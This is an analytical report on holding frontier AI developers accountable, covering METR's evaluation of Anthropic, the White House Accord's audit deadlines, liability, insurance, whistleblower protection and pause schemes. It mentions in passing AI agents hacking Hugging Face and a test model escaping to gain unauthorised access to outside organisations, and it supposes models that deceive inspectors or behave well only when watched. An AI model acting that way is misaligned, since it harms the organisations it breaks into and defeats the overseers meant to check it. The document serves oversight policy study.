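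METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about that figure. If the guess is right and Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI.

The researchers themselves report a much larger effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees in informal polls said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these reports little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

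AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

#### A correction to Anthropic's public report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

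The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its main threshold for automated research at two years of progress in one year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

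Without access to the private report, outsiders could not have known how close Anthropic was to that line. This is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can improve on a company's account of itself. But METR did not publish its opinion until November 5, almost four months after the July date for which it assessed the models. In that time, a company moving at twice its old speed would make as much progress as it once made in nearly eight months.

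### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a list of what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of progress in training methods, intermediate measures of performance, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

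Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The argument for redaction is fair, and people who fear a race should take it seriously. If Anthropic has found a way to double its speed, a full explanation might help every competitor do the same. But redaction also suits the company, because it protects a commercial advantage and hides evidence that outsiders could use to judge whether the company is moving too fast. Readers who have seen only the redacted version cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

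This is a serious problem for competitive accountability. Rivals are among the few people who could properly judge technical evidence about training, but they are also the readers Anthropic most wants to keep it from. As competition intensifies, each company has more reason to hide the evidence its rivals would need to see.

METR's public protest has some value, because readers now know that evidence is missing, roughly what it concerns, and that METR thinks the public has to rely too much on METR's judgement. The October terms may also improve matters by limiting redactions to a few categories. METR began this assessment two months before Anthropic announced those terms, when the company could redact any non-public information. However, the new categories still include details of how models are built, which Anthropic could interpret broadly.

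Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, midway through METR's work and before METR had reached any conclusion. A cap on computing power for capabilities is one of the more promising ways to slow development, and it would depend on someone auditing that split. METR never asked to try the unreleased models, so its conclusions rest on records and interviews.

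### Can METR be a meaningful check?

The writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no. The essay appeared on September 16, after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and a month before METR's new access began. It makes four objections:

1. **Personal ties.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would have to turn the job down.
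2. **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.
3. **Money.** METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what the companies sell. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.
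4. **Authority.** Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot tell them to leave. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's own statements support parts of this. During its six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without public notice.

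METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the section did not "adequately" support its conclusion. METR objected that a staff survey central to the argument was too small and too badly framed to show much about the level of risk. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. The November assessment was also awkward for Anthropic, because it drew attention to how much had been removed and appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

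METR has also said in the past that it did not mean to present itself as an auditor or a source of meaningful oversight. Much of Gyges's complaint is therefore about Amodei's comparison with banking, which is indeed overstated.

The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR has told the public that Anthropic's reasoning was weak and that a threshold may have been crossed, but Anthropic did not have to act on either point. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It has faced no penalty for its candour so far, but nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

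A handful of experts can review an argument or analyse a set of test scores, but they are too few to watch thousands of employees and a much larger number of AI agents. INPO sends about 20 inspectors to even a single nuclear plant.

Anthropic seems to accept that its arrangement needs firmer backing. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by December 15 how governments could fund outside evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

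### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government has asked AI companies to arrange their own checks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the agreement as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures.

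The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at each company: internal controls, staff who monitor whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the staff's and auditor's reports. The companies also agreed to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

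The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". By the end of the day, opponents had blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

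Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

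#### The deadlines

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
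| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, since anyone can see on January 1 whether it has named an auditor. They are a much weaker guide to the quality of the audit. The company chooses its own auditor and writes the minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The timetable does not require anyone to publish the results. An auditor could find that a company's controls do not work, report this to the board committee and have no right to tell anyone else.

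The Accord gives the public less information than Anthropic's arrangement with METR does, because METR can publish its conclusions and complain about what is missing. Its advantage is that it commits five other large companies to some kind of outside check, including Meta and xAI, which have shown less interest in the idea than Anthropic. It also gives a board formal notice of any failure the auditor reports, so directors would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

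Six companies each need an auditor by the end of December, and suitable ones will be hard to find because few organisations understand frontier models well enough to judge the controls on them. METR has 35 employees and could not supply many large teams. Some companies will probably turn to consulting or accounting firms, which have plenty of staff but often hope to sell other services to the same client.

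## What competitive accountability would need in order to work

An auditor who finds a dangerous fault achieves little if the developer can suppress the report or continue development anyway. Competitive accountability has to meet six conditions to work, and so far it meets none of them fully.

### Six conditions

#### Outsiders can see dangerous work before it causes harm

Rivals can usually examine only the models a developer has released, but unreleased models can also do damage. For example, Hugging Face learned what OpenAI was testing only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

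Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. They want auditors to interview staff and examine how a company trains its models, divides its computing power and makes decisions about safety. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit relies partly on what the developer says.

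Giving auditors more access makes leaks more likely. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too secret to share. The summaries would be useful only if that system did not overlook the same problems as the developer.

#### They gain by reporting it

A competitor may win customers by exposing a developer's fault, though the two companies may prefer not to expose each other. An employee who exposes one may lose their job. An evaluator such as METR earns a reputation for honesty but may lose its access to the developer's models. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks. These people would gain the most from exposing a careless developer, but they have almost no chance of discovering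 what it is doing.

#### The developer cannot pay or dismiss them

Auditors in Gujarat told the truth more often once the factories no longer chose or paid them. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it chose METR and can end METR's access. Each company in the White House Accord will hire its own auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the board that oversees American accounting firms.

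Cooling-off periods would affect many people because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but an inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat that developer leniently. But strict limits on such moves would discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming inspectors.

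#### Someone can stop the work

Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm, and the technical ability in cases of physical harm or involving AI agents.

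American law does little to provide either. An executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and state laws require reports and disclosures but do not let officials halt a system. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Perez wants a legal duty to maintain that ability wherever an agent can be stopped, and emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on.

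#### Checking keeps up with development

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor daily changes.

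METR published its opinion of Anthropic's July models in November. By then, a developer that replaces its best model every two months would be about two generations ahead. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give inspectors more time.

#### Carelessness costs more than it saves

A developer thinking of cutting precautions can compare what it would save with what it might lose. A penalty deters it if

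*d* × *F* > *g*,

where *d* is the chance that someone detects the carelessness, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from cutting precautions. The penalty includes lost customers as well as fines.

Suppose that skipping three months of safety tests would earn a developer an extra $2 billion.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $20 billion |
| 25% | More than $8 billion |
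| 50% | More than $4 billion |
| 100% | More than $2 billion |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Neither fine alone would deter this developer, even if it were certain to be caught.

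Inspectors also have to be accurate. If a careful developer has a chance *e* of facing the same penalty by mistake, taking care protects it less, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *F* > *g*. With a 25 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of a mistake, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion instead of $8 billion.

### Why liability fails for a catastrophe

Lawsuits usually penalise harm after it happens, which works badly when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

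Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expresses the problem mathematically. Someone who must pay for any harm he causes will choose the level of care *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*),

where *x* also stands for the cost of that care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *y* is his assets and *h* is the harm. For society as a whole, the best choice minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two differ whenever the harm exceeds the assets.

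Take a developer with $100 billion in assets whose model might cause $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $1.5 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduces the expected harm by $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth buying. What the developer does depends on the legal rule:

- **Strict liability** makes it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The precaution reduces its expected loss by 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it saves money by doing without.
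- **Negligence** makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. By taking the precaution it escapes liability altogether, which is worth 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion. It therefore buys the precaution.

Shavell shows that the negligence rule generally gives injurers with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. But it requires a court to decide what proper care would have been, and even experts do not know what proper care against misalignment is. The rule would also fail in this example if the developer had less than $75 billion.

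#### How much could AI companies pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. He thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a bill that size, but that it could bankrupt many of the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. Anthropic has since raised more than $81 billion when it went public.

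If a catastrophe killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, the damages would total $1 trillion, 50 times Trout's limit. If AI killed everyone or permanently took control, there would be no court to award damages. A company's managers would still want to protect their own lives, but that won't make them careful if they wrongly believe the danger is tiny.

#### Penalising carelessness before the harm

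Economists who study accidents distinguish between injurers who never reach court and those who cannot pay, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but raising it beyond what the company owns has no further effect.

Inspections largely avoid this problem because they can catch carelessness before it does harm. The penalty then has to exceed only what the developer gained by being careless, not the damage it might have done. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, an $8 billion penalty deters a developer from skipping tests, and a developer with $100 billion could pay it. Accountability for catastrophic risk therefore depends much more on inspections than on lawsuits.

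### Making developers pay for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend liability to catastrophes that no court could compensate. He starts with strict liability, which American law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, your neighbour has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions.

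In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He would therefore let courts award extra damages after a smaller incident that came close to such a disaster.

Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a minor incident. If a court would add $5 billion to the damages for the minor incident, the developer can expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk. The payment would also come due before a catastrophe that might leave no one to collect it. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such damages, because it did limited harm but showed that OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents.

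#### Objections to near-miss damages

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also doubts that the damages would give developers a clear signal. In the example above, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would add $50 million, while one that put it at 1 in 1,000 would add $50 billion.

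In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil himself lists several weaknesses of liability. Near-miss damages cannot deter a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can take control. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that build AI themselves are largely immune from lawsuits. Liability also does little to fund safety research, because competitors can use the results without paying for them.

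Developers might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to behave well only where outsiders would notice. A developer that discovered its own near miss would also have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil still argues for making liability central, in response to three scholars who would use it mainly to fill gaps until governments pass proper regulations. Their more modest view seems better suited to catastrophic risk, since dangers that give no warning most need a remedy other than liability.

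### Compulsory insurance

Insurers collect premiums in advance, so a developer would pay something for the risk it takes even if it could never pay for the harm. Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected loss is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save him $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would reduce his expected loss by only $100.

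Insurance encourages an AI developer to take care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium whatever it does, and insurance weakens its reason to take care. The insurer would therefore need much the same access as an auditor.

According to Trout (2025), existing insurance policies leave most AI catastrophes uninsured. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for each claim. He wants the law to make developers buy insurance, but only against catastrophes, from a specialised insurer. Ideally, the developers would own this insurer together, which would give each a reason to watch the others. He would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be paying premiums to itself.

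Trout came to think, to his surprise, that compulsory insurance could do more good by correcting founders' overconfidence and the pressure of the race than by covering damages that companies can't pay. That is plausible, because an insurer bears some of the losses from a disaster but gains little if its client wins the race. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged clients to hide information. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

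#### When the risk is too large for insurers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, draws on nuclear power for a way to keep such risks insurable. It proposes that AI developers alone should be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a fixed limit. In practice, a company's assets already limit what it pays, so a fixed limit may not encourage much more carelessness.

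Above that limit, Trout proposes that the government insure developers and charge them according to their risk. No government could pay out after human extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax on creating it, and the government could spend the revenue on safety research.

Someone would still have to set the insurance premium, and people who disagree about the size of the risk would disagree about the premium too. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk justifies a premium of $1 billion a year, while a 1 in 100 risk justifies $100 billion. Few developers could afford the higher premium, so it would have much the same effect as a pause.

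### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees can often see dangerous work long before an inspector does. Under California's law, large developers must give staff a way to report dangers, and anyone who uses it is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Every year, developers must also remind employees responsible for managing serious safety risks of their rights.

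California's whistleblower protection is narrower than its supporters wanted. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments removed contractors from it. Contractors may see as much as employees do. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late changes also reduced the number of people who qualified. Embedded evaluators might also fall outside the law, since they work at the developer but for another organisation.

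Protection at best leaves whistleblowers no worse off, but a reward could make reporting worthwhile. America's securities regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. On those terms, California's maximum fine would earn an informant at most $300,000, which is not much to an employee with millions in company shares. The maximum EU fine in the earlier example would earn the informant up to $450 million. A reward that large would tempt almost anyone to report a real danger, but it would also tempt some people to make false claims. Regulators would need staff who understand frontier models to check each claim before paying.

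### Fines in California and the European Union

#### SB 53

California's law, SB 53, lets the state fine a large developer that does not publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. According to the legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, allowed some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers give the state only confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, so rivals cannot search the assessments for faults.

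California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called this gap a mistake.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but agrees that California needs better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53.

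SB 53 may well be a good way to gather evidence, but it is a very weak deterrent. In the example of the skipped tests, the developer would gain 2,000 times the maximum fine.

#### The planned EU investigations

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face and a test in which an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

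*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that legal experts doubt the law covers this.

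Whether the exemption covers dangerous tests matters more than the size of any fine. If it covers them, the EU will have little power over models until they are ready for sale, and a developer could avoid penalties by keeping its most dangerous work internal. If the Commission wins, developers would have a financial reason to secure their tests, even for models they never release.

### Using inspections to trigger and verify a pause

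Inspectors could also supply the evidence for a pause. Amodei's proposed law goes some way towards this, since it would let the government block a model that evaluators found to be unsafe. A fuller scheme might work as follows:

1. Before a developer trains a new model, a regulator sets out which test results or incidents would require it to stop.
2. Evaluators, insurers, rivals and whistleblowers send evidence to the regulator, which can check it without the developer's permission.
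3. If the evidence meets the standard, the regulator stops work on that model. Other developers with similar models get a short time to show that theirs do not have the same fault, and must also stop if they cannot.
4. Evaluators inside the companies check records of computing power to confirm that the work has stopped.
5. Work resumes in stages once the evaluators agree that the developer has fixed the fault.

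The careless developer stops first, so its rivals still have a motive to expose it. Competition law is less of an obstacle because a regulator orders the stop.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed part of this sequence. The order came after evidence of a jailbreak, and according to Perez, Anthropic restored full access after training a filter to block it. But the government had set no standard in advance and published no specific finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the suspension was justified.

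A developer would also need a reason to report its own failures. Suppose reporting a failure leads to a pause that costs the developer $1 billion, while a developer that hides the failure has a 25 percent chance of being caught and facing the same pause plus a fine. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine exceeds $3 billion, so the regulator would have to punish concealment much more severely than the failure itself.

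Competitive accountability cannot help if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself. A model that deceived every inspector, for example, would never trigger a pause. People who think this scenario is likely have good reason to want a halt that does not depend on such evidence, or at least a capability limit for every model, including those that pass their tests.

### Could each response weaken the other?

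Some supporters of a moratorium worry that inspections would make a dangerous race look respectable. If auditors approve a company's precautions, politicians may conclude that they need not slow the company down, even if the auditors checked only whether it had followed its own rules. On the day President Trump signed the voluntary Accord, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews compulsory. The timing does not prove that one caused the other, but it shows how easily weak accountability can replace a stronger form.

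The threat of a pause can also undermine accountability. Developers will be less open with evaluators who might shut down their most valuable project. They may define dangerous capabilities narrowly or avoid tests they might fail. Anthropic's old promise to pause created the same temptation. A campaign for a worldwide ban might also use up political support that could have secured inspections sooner.

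The two campaigns nevertheless need many of the same things. MIRI's treaty depends on inspectors, records of computing power and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help expose a careless developer. The 2023 letter proposed audits and liability as well as a pause. Supporters of a moratorium could therefore back an inspection law without giving up their main demand, provided the law specified in advance which findings would stop development. Without such a rule, a developer could keep passing audits while its models became too capable for the auditors to understand.
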